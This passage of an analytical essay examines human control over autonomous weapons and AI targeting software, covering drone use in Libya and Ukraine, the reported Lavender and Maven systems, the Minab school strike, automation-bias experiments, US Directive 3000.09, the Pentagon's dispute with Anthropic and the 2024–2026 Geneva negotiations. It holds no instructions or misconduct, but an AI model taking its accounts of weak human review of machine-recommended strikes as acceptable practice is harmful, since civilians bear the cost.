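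If STM is right, an operator watched the video, chose a vehicle or a group of soldiers, and could call off the attack while the link held. If the panel is right, an operator chose roughly where and when to send the drone, but without a link could not see what it had found or stop the attack. Control would then have depended on how large an area the drone searched, for how long, and what its software classified as a target, none of which is public. The incident is weak evidence that such an attack took place, though it shows that a United Nations panel thought one plausible by 2020.

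In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says part of the appeal of autonomy is that a weapon that needs no operator can keep working where the signal is lost. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he calls autonomous weapons "a battlefield reality" in that war. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also lists Ukraine as a place where armies are deploying them. Neither publication describes a particular attack in which software chose the target.

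Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the common arrangement. A pilot finds a target on video and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone into the target even if jamming cuts the link. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This largely explains why soldiers want it. She judged in early 2025 that Ukrainian drones were only partly autonomous.

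The ICRC would not count a drone of this sort as autonomous. The pilot decides to strike late in the flight, while watching live video, and loses control only at the end. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from a truck, nobody can call it off for the last 25 seconds. The driver might get out and surrender in that time. But a gunner cannot call back a shell either, and usually has a poorer view of the target before firing.

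The strongest claim of full autonomy in Ukraine comes from Saker, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. In October 2023 David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* that the company said its Scout drone had attacked on its own, on a small scale, and could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. If this is true, soldiers chose the area and the types of target, and the software chose which vehicle to attack. Saker benefits commercially from the claim, so it deserves some caution, as does STM's denial. The claim is technically plausible, though, because a drone that can already track a truck in its camera image needs little more than a reliable way of recognising trucks to find one itself, although that reliability is difficult to achieve.

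### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Software that recommends targets matters to the treaty debate, though it is not itself an autonomous weapon, because it raises the question of how much control a person exercises by ordering a strike that software recommended.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. By this account, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes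 marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Fortune (2024) cautioned that these accounts were unverified.

At 20 seconds each, an officer would need about five and a half hours to review 1,000 of these recommendations. At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 100 of the 1,000 people should not have been marked. Checking that the target is male removes only the women among them, so if there are five women, the other 95 mistakes go through. At the same rates, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, and 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake.

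A more serious review, at half an hour per person, would take one officer 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, for 1,000 recommendations. If it caught nine in ten of the 100 mistakes, ten would remain. An army that wants the software's speed has a strong incentive to skip most of this review, even though the review is what makes the human decision worthwhile.

The figure of 100 is a rough estimate. By Abraham's account, it comes from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen targets, which found the system 90 per cent accurate. If the sample was 300, chance alone would allow about 66 to 134 errors per 1,000. The check also measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is a looser test than the law's, under which membership of the military wing makes someone a target but a job in the civil administration does not. The number of wrongful deaths could also differ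 from the number of wrong recommendations, because some of the people may never have been attacked and a strike on a family home could kill several others who were on no list.

The Israeli military denies the story. In a statement first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that its tools autonomously select targets. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups. The IDF says that appearing in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst has to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. A second tool, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for the analyst to investigate,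 under the same rules. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one.

Part of the IDF's reply conflicts with Abraham's account, mainly over whether Lavender rates people or only stores information about them. But much of the reply concerns what IDF directives require, while the officers were describing what they did. These could both be accurate if officers under pressure ignored the directives or treated twenty seconds as an independent examination. The IDF does not give a review time or an error rate in either statement. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main issue is therefore the quality of the review, and only records of how long analysts spent and how often they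 rejected a suggestion could settle it.

Anyone in this chain can stop the attack by refusing to approve it, until a pilot or missile crew fires. By the IDF's account, three people have a real opportunity to do so, but by Abraham's account, an officer has the authority to refuse and almost nothing to base that decision on.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States used similar software on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and ranks possible targets by priority. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude added a further layer of reasoning to the system. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

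Many teams worked at once, and planners had presumably prepared some targets long before, so the rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a better indication of each person's workload. It reports that in an earlier demonstration by an Army corps, 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. If the amount of work was the same, each person was responsible for a hundred times as much. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each package of intelligence, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

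Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave the official position in March, DefenseScoop reported: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 168, most of them children. The building stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

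The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, but American media reported some of its findings in September. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised them. Investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on artificial intelligence. The military had listed the site as a military facility years before. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

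EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but that decision would have depended on the accuracy of the file. Even a conscientious officer who opened it and saw a Revolutionary Guards facility had no reason to refuse. The staff relied on the software to catch outdated data, but its maker did not accept that responsibility, so nobody was checking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it, is meant to rule out this kind of gap.

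More automation could help with this problem. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of artificial intelligence to verify intelligence. Software may be better than tired analysts at comparing thousands of old entries with recent pictures. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of strikes.

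There is little evidence so far on whether target-recommendation software has reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm there. Civilian harm rose over the period, but Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, since the pace and purpose of an air campaign can change at the same time as its software.

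### Experiments on automation bias

Even an officer with time to spare may accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a security setting, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Japan. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

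Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was randomly assigned to come from a human analyst or an algorithm, which was either extensively tested or still in testing, and to be right or wrong.

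People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of artificial intelligence. It was about 20 per cent among those with the least, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that they learn its limits as they learn more about it. With advice from an algorithm, harder images raised the rate by only about 3.5 percentage points, and a description of extensive testing raised it by only about 1.7.

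These figures include people who were right to change their answers because the advice was correct. They also include many rounds in which the advice must have matched the first answer, leaving no reason to switch, so the rate when the advice disagreed was probably well above 23 per cent. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple task that junior personnel would perform, but they did not test soldiers.

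*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), a later study, comes closer to measuring the damage. It reports two experiments with several hundred people in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision most of the time, and their accuracy fell substantially. Following the random advice could help only by luck. However, the task was deliberately hard, and people who are unsure of their memory have some reason to listen to a second opinion. An analyst with a file to consult might resist bad advice better.

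Real accidents suggest that training alone is not enough. Horowitz and Kahn describe two from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which crews of the Patriot air-defence missile killed three friendly airmen in total. The automated system misidentified the aircraft, and established practice inclined the crews to accept its settings. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy and argue that training, design and procedures, which an army has to get right before an operator uses the system, can reduce automation bias.

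### Limits on time, area and target type

Someone who approves every attack may therefore have less control than someone who sets tight limits in advance and approves no attack individually. The officer in Abraham's account sees each name but learns almost nothing from it, whereas the captain with Phalanx has good reason to expect the gun to shoot only at certain kinds of things, even though he never sees the missile in time to act.

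Limiting the duration and area of a weapon's search can greatly reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose that, on average, one civilian vehicle that a weapon would mistake for its target enters each square kilometre of a region every 100 hours. A commander could expect about two such vehicles to enter the area during a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres, but only about one in every 600 ten-minute searches of one square kilometre. The tighter limits reduce the exposure 1,200-fold, even though the commander hasn't inspected any targets. Restricting the type of target reduces it further, since many civilian objects look like an army truck but few emit the signal of an air-defence radar. This is why the ICRC wants a treaty to limit duration, area and type of target together.

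The calculation is reliable only if vehicles arrive at a steady, known rate. If the square kilometre contains a road on which 60 such vehicles an hour are carrying people out of a town, ten will arrive in ten minutes. Limits give control only if the commander knows the area and it stays much the same until the weapon has finished. A longer search gives the area more time to change, and a commander who cannot see what is happening or recall the weapon cannot correct a mistaken assumption.

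Limits also fail when the sensor cannot detect the difference between a lawful target and a protected one. Restricting where a drone operates will not help it recognise that a soldier in a trench is trying to surrender. For weapons aimed at people, limits cannot replace a human decision close to the moment of attack, even if the person sometimes gets it wrong. Those who object to automated killing on grounds of dignity would add that limits do not answer their objection.

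Limits on a weapon's area and flight time do not help if the target itself is a mistake. The missile that hit the school at Minab apparently went where its planners sent it, so a smaller area or a shorter flight would not have saved the school. A person reviewing the strike might have saved it if they had a recent satellite picture, a few minutes to look at it and the authority to cancel the strike, because the school's football pitch had been visible in satellite images for years.

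## The United States directive on human judgment

In November 2012, five months before Article 36 published its proposal, the United States Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive's main requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than the meaningful human control that campaigners ask for. The department kept this requirement when it revised the directive in January 2023.

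The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out how to get approval to develop and field autonomous weapons. It does not ban them or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Admiral Cooper's promise in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot went further than the directive.

The 2023 revision mostly made the approval process easier to follow by adding a flow chart and a working group to prepare cases for senior officials. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Klare of the Washington-based Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the new text was meant to tell commanders and project managers they could go ahead.

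### What the directive requires

The directive does not define "appropriate levels", so we have to infer what the phrase requires from the more specific rules around it. Testing and training must give the department sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or request further input from an operator. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show what the system is doing, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

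In the earlier example, a commander sends an aircraft to search a hundred square kilometres for three rocket launchers. Under the directive, the commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the two-hour limit and the type of target. The directive does not require a live picture or a new order for each launcher. But before the army could field the aircraft, senior officials would have to check that its design and intended use took account of risks to "non-targets". An aircraft that cannot recognise civilians might fail that check if the army planned to use it near villages.

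The directive requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour and try to hack the weapon. If it uses artificial intelligence, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. After any later software change, they must check that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive sets no numerical standards, such as a maximum error rate. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything.

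Some evidence from October 2026 suggests that the department may not be meeting its own standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Still, the directive requires monitoring of the autonomous weapons that go through senior review, and the office responsible for teaching the principles had filled only three of its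 ten posts.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Government lawyers must review the weapon at both stages. If the department later makes a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, it must seek approval again.

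Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, though the ordinary rules on testing and legality still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they fire only at equipment;
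- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, if they fire only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

A supervised Phalanx gun protecting a crewed warship from missiles fits the second exemption. The first covers a drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has picked out, and a missile fired at a particular formation of tanks, even if the missile selects which tank to hit. But a particular model of tank does not count as a "specific target group", so a weapon that searches an area for any tank of that model needs senior review, as do the small aircraft that circle in search of a type of radar.

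None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that is meant to attack people. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban such weapons, whereas the directive would allow one if the senior officials approved it.

The directive excludes, among other things, mines, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion is probably the most important in light of the strike on Minab. Under the directive, software such as Maven can recommend targets without senior review, as long as people select the targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said would be a "big change".

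The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

The department does not discuss the reviews, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how strict they are or whether weapons have been approved or rejected. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unsuccessful attempts to find out.

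### Judgement and control

The American phrase differs from "meaningful human control" in almost every word. Article 36 noted, when it defended "meaningful", that "appropriate" makes the standard depend on context.

People can exercise "judgement" long before an attack. Engineers exercise it when they decide which radar signals a weapon should treat as hostile, and a commander exercises it when deciding where to send the weapon. The directive concerns the judgement of commanders and operators, so the commander's judgement could be enough, but the engineers' would not be enough by itself. "Control" suggests a power that continues during the attack, such as the power to redirect a weapon or call it off. A commander who launches a well-understood weapon that cannot be recalled has exercised judgement but has no control in this sense once the weapon is in the air.

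The obligation also differs, because the directive requires designers to allow people to exercise judgement, while Article 36 wanted people to actually exercise control over each individual attack.

In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States argued that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, function and kind of warfare, so the standard has to be flexible. It also argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by reflexively approving whatever the machine recommended.

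Some delegations in Geneva also object to "human control" because the term does not appear in existing IHL, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, and the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, even if its wording is not already in the law.

The argument about reflexive approval is sound, but it does little to undermine *meaningful* human control. It applies only to the weak notion of control that Roff and Moyes had already rejected with their example of the "fire" button.

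The argument for flexibility is stronger, because a ship's gun firing at missiles and a drone searching for soldiers need different kinds of supervision. But the department decides what is appropriate in reviews it does not publish. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but criticised the department for leaving it as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. Replacing "judgement" with "control" would not solve this problem without more specific rules, because a government could interpret "control" just as loosely.

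The two ideas overlap in practice. The department's ethical principles, which the directive applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. This ability is control in the ordinary sense, although it is of little use if nobody is watching the system. The definition of meaningful human control that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015 also has much the same requirements as the directive. This is not surprising, since Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 version (Scharre, 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*), and Horowitz later explained the 2023 version to reporters as a Pentagon official. The United States could probably accept their definition. Roff and Moyes's definition, which requires a person to make a legal judgment for each attack, would constrain it much more.

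### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the department's policy on autonomous weapons became part of a dispute over a software contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prohibited customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions.

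Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not exist yet. This is weaker than the objection based on dignity, because better technology and oversight could answer it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and was asking only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. If so, the immediate disagreement was more about who had the right to rule out such weapons than about whether to build them. Hegseth had said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not do quite what people intend.

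When Anthropic continued to refuse, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Varella, who campaigns for a treaty, calls this retaliation. Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked them, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

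The reported wording of OpenAI's contract shows why the directive's exact language matters. The contract bars the department from using OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But the directive requires the opportunity for human judgement and does not use the phrase "human control". Read literally, the clause might rule out very little. The department can also rewrite its own policy, so the clause protects against autonomous use only as long as the department wants it to.

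The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should decide, because a company that could disable a system during a war would take control away from the commanders accountable for its use. Some critics of the Pentagon also dislike leaving the matter to companies. Varella cites an article by Jessica Dorsey and four other scholars, who argue that companies cannot be the last line of defence against unreasonable government demands. This argument, however, supports public rules strict enough to make the company's restriction unnecessary, and "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law and policy behind it.

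The military continued to use Claude in the war in Iran as part of Maven, with people approving the targets. Neither Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons nor the directive's senior review was designed for that kind of use.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump took the Pentagon's side of the argument in a memorandum he signed on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that the memorandum puts accountability for military AI in the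 chain of command, not with outside regulators.

The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required him to have it reviewed every year after that. It does not specify whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the senior reviews or the exemptions. Its general policy requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI, which could mean fewer reviews. But agencies must also ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is closer to the campaigners' idea of control during an attack than "appropriate levels of human judgment" is.

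By late September, more than three weeks after the deadline, the government had not released a revised directive, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The 2023 version was then still the latest available to the public.

Members of Congress have raised concerns about the rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an accident could lead other countries to withdraw access to bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This military argument for careful testing does not depend on any view about dignity or a treaty.

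The pressure to field weapons quickly is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Three senior officials can closely examine a few new weapons a year, but would find it harder to examine dozens, each with frequent software changes.

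Senator Mark Kelly has proposed adding a requirement for human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Depending on its final wording, such a law could still leave it unclear when a person must exercise that authority, but the Pentagon could not remove the requirement simply by reissuing a directive.

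## How the Geneva draft on human control was written and cut, 2024 to 2026

While the Pentagon applied its own directive, American diplomats were negotiating international rules in Geneva. The GGE worked from a "rolling text", a draft set of rules that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising from 2024 to 2026. The text was the "set of elements" that states had asked for in 2023, not a draft treaty. When the last session opened, in den Bosch told delegates that they had to deliver "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The transcripts of these meetings are automatic and unofficial, so a few words may be wrong.

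Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of the text dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. Further versions followed on 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. In July the chair copied the June version into a draft final report, and on 11 August he circulated suggested changes to it. The December version begins with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could reopen any sentence until the last evening.

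### Bans and regulations

The draft follows the two-tier approach of bans and regulation. The December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS would ban the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that armies cannot use in compliance with IHL. It would also ban attacks on civilians with LAWS. These acts are already illegal with any weapon. A further ban, more specific to autonomy, covers LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". An army that launched a weapon it barely understood would break this rule even if the weapon hit only tanks.

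The second tier covers autonomous weapons that armies may use. States should review the weapons' legality, test them in realistic simulations, train the people who use them and try to reduce automation bias. This tier also includes the rule on human control.

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ban on unforeseeable effects puts into practice what IHL already prohibits as indiscriminate. The ICRC wanted the first tier to include its proposed ban on weapons that target people, because it struggled to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also warned that police might acquire them. The July draft contained no such ban, so its first tier would mostly outlaw what was already unlawful.

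### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The December text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the word "meaningful". In a debate on 1 September 2026, transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Sweden's delegate said that the discussions had for many years shown broad support for meaningful human control, and that the newer phrase was already a compromise for Sweden and many other states. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation. Adding "judgement" brought the phrase closer to the American directive and made it easier to count people's decisions before launch toward the requirement.

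The rule also changed. An early version, apparently the one from late 2024, included a ban on systems without context-appropriate human control, according to Digital Watch's summary. Under such a ban, using one of these systems would be unlawful even if every strike complied with IHL.

The May 2025 version used the longer phrase, which included "judgment" and left the timing of human control open. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair then asked states which factors should decide the "necessary amount and timing" of that control.

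By December 2025, human judgement and control was "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, "in particular IHL". This makes control a means of obeying other rules. An army that could show that its weapon complied with IHL under very little supervision could argue that it needed no more. The text then lists measures by which states "should" ensure judgement and control:

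- They should operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethical considerations.
- They should make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- They should not let the system significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
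- They should be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
- They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

These measures would not clearly rule out the two-hour search for rocket launchers described earlier. The commander limited the area, duration and type of target, and could call the aircraft back. The text sets no standard for "adequately" anticipating a weapon's effects, though a lawyer might argue that nobody can do so with an aircraft that does not recognise civilians. The word "should" also makes every measure a recommendation.

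### "Good faith human judgement and care"

In March 2026 the United States proposed a different phrase, "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella. The first half has a precedent in the group's 2019 report, under which people must make certain judgements in good faith on the information available to them at the time. A commander who checks the evidence honestly but is wrong has met that standard. "Care" describes how someone acts and does not require any particular power over the weapon. A commander who launched a weapon carefully and in good faith would therefore comply even if nobody could stop it afterwards.

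The American delegate explained his government's reasons on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that control and human judgement help armies carry out the rules on attacks but "should not be legal rules or standards" themselves. He added that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that armies had for decades built automated measures of control into weapons, which gave effect to human judgements about what the law required. He also disliked the term "context-appropriate" unless the text explained it, and wanted a separate paragraph listing the relevant factors, including the operational context, people's capabilities and limitations, and the weapon's characteristics.

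Turkey added that human control is not a rule of customary law, which requires both consistent practice by states and a belief that the law obliges them to follow it. This seems right about the law in 2026, but it doesn't settle what a new instrument should contain, because states often write treaties to create obligations that don't exist in customary law. Ireland's delegate made a similar point, saying that the convention exists because general principles need elaborating as new weapons emerge.

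The chair's summer draft made some concessions to the sceptics. It still required "human judgement and control with regard to LAWS", in the ICRC's description, but said this did not imply "constant direct human control". This wording would allow a weapon to attack while nobody is watching, provided people exercise control in some other way. The draft also dropped the rule limiting targets to military objects. The ICRC had wanted to keep a stricter version that allowed only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and excluded objects such as a bus requisitioned by troops.

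### Moving the word "human"

In August the chair suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". He explained on 1 September that some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". To balance the change, he proposed adding that human beings may exercise control "directly or indirectly", but only if they have determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL.

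The new word order matters because, if "human" describes only the judgement, a software limit or an automatic shut-off could count as the control. Portugal worried that people might read the phrase as allowing control without a human in the loop. Egypt said a state might consider a system compliant because of its technical controls alone, with human judgement "reduced to an afterthought". South Korea and the United States welcomed the change, and India said it was comfortable with the result.

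The United States also objected to the balancing sentence. Its delegate accepted that people must make judgements in good faith. He did not accept that the law requires a specific finding of compliance before an attack, and said that making one was not always practically possible. Without that requirement, it would be much harder to say what a person must have decided before using indirect control.

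Ireland proposed a stronger version, in which people could still exercise control directly or indirectly but "must retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". The Irish delegate wanted to prevent one decision before activation from substituting for human judgement indefinitely. He argued that the longer a weapon operates, the wider the gap between the decision and the use of force, and the less the decision means. Austria agreed that a single authorisation in advance could not be enough.

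Ireland's sentence would rule out a weapon that searches for hours and cannot be recalled. It would restrict our commander's aircraft less, since that could be recalled but sent back no pictures. Germany liked most of the proposal but wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system" because the phrase might imply constant oversight. Without those words, being able to change one's mind before launch might satisfy the rule.

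Czechia took nearly the opposite view to Austria's. Its delegate said people could exercise the relevant judgement during legal review, testing and preparation, by setting the target profile, the area and the time limits. But he said no army may hand the legal assessment itself to another autonomous system. The two countries' disagreement closely resembles Horowitz and Scharre's with Roff and Moyes about timing.

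States also disagreed about whether to limit the number of engagements, meaning how many times a weapon may attack before a person has to intervene. The chair proposed deleting this limit, and Czechia, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Spain and Turkey supported him, so the pressure to loosen the text did not come only from the United States and Russia. Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and Portugal wanted to keep the limit. Czechia pointed out that a defensive system may have to fire many times within seconds if several threats arrive at once. That argument is good for a ship's gun but weaker for an aircraft that spends hours looking for trucks.

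The adopted report refers to "control and human judgment", in the order the Americans preferred. Italy's delegate said afterwards that people exercise it "directly or indirectly". The report kept the word "control", which campaigners had fought for since 2013, instead of replacing it with "good faith human judgement and care", but it dropped the word "human" before "control".

### Paragraph 25 and its critic

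Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, characterizes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, quotes and criticises this characterization in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

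According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record before the adoption. Whether a system counts depends on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A drone built to destroy unoccupied radars would therefore count if it could also kill a radar crew. States had argued for days about whether to mention lethal force. Belgium feared that doing so would exclude weapons without an inherently lethal capability, while Greece called lethality a crucial element.

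The paragraph does not cover a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets. Norway's delegate gave the examples of a vehicle with a particular licence plate and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". If people choose only a category, such as rocket launchers, and the system decides which ones to attack, it is a LAWS. The American directive makes roughly the same distinction.

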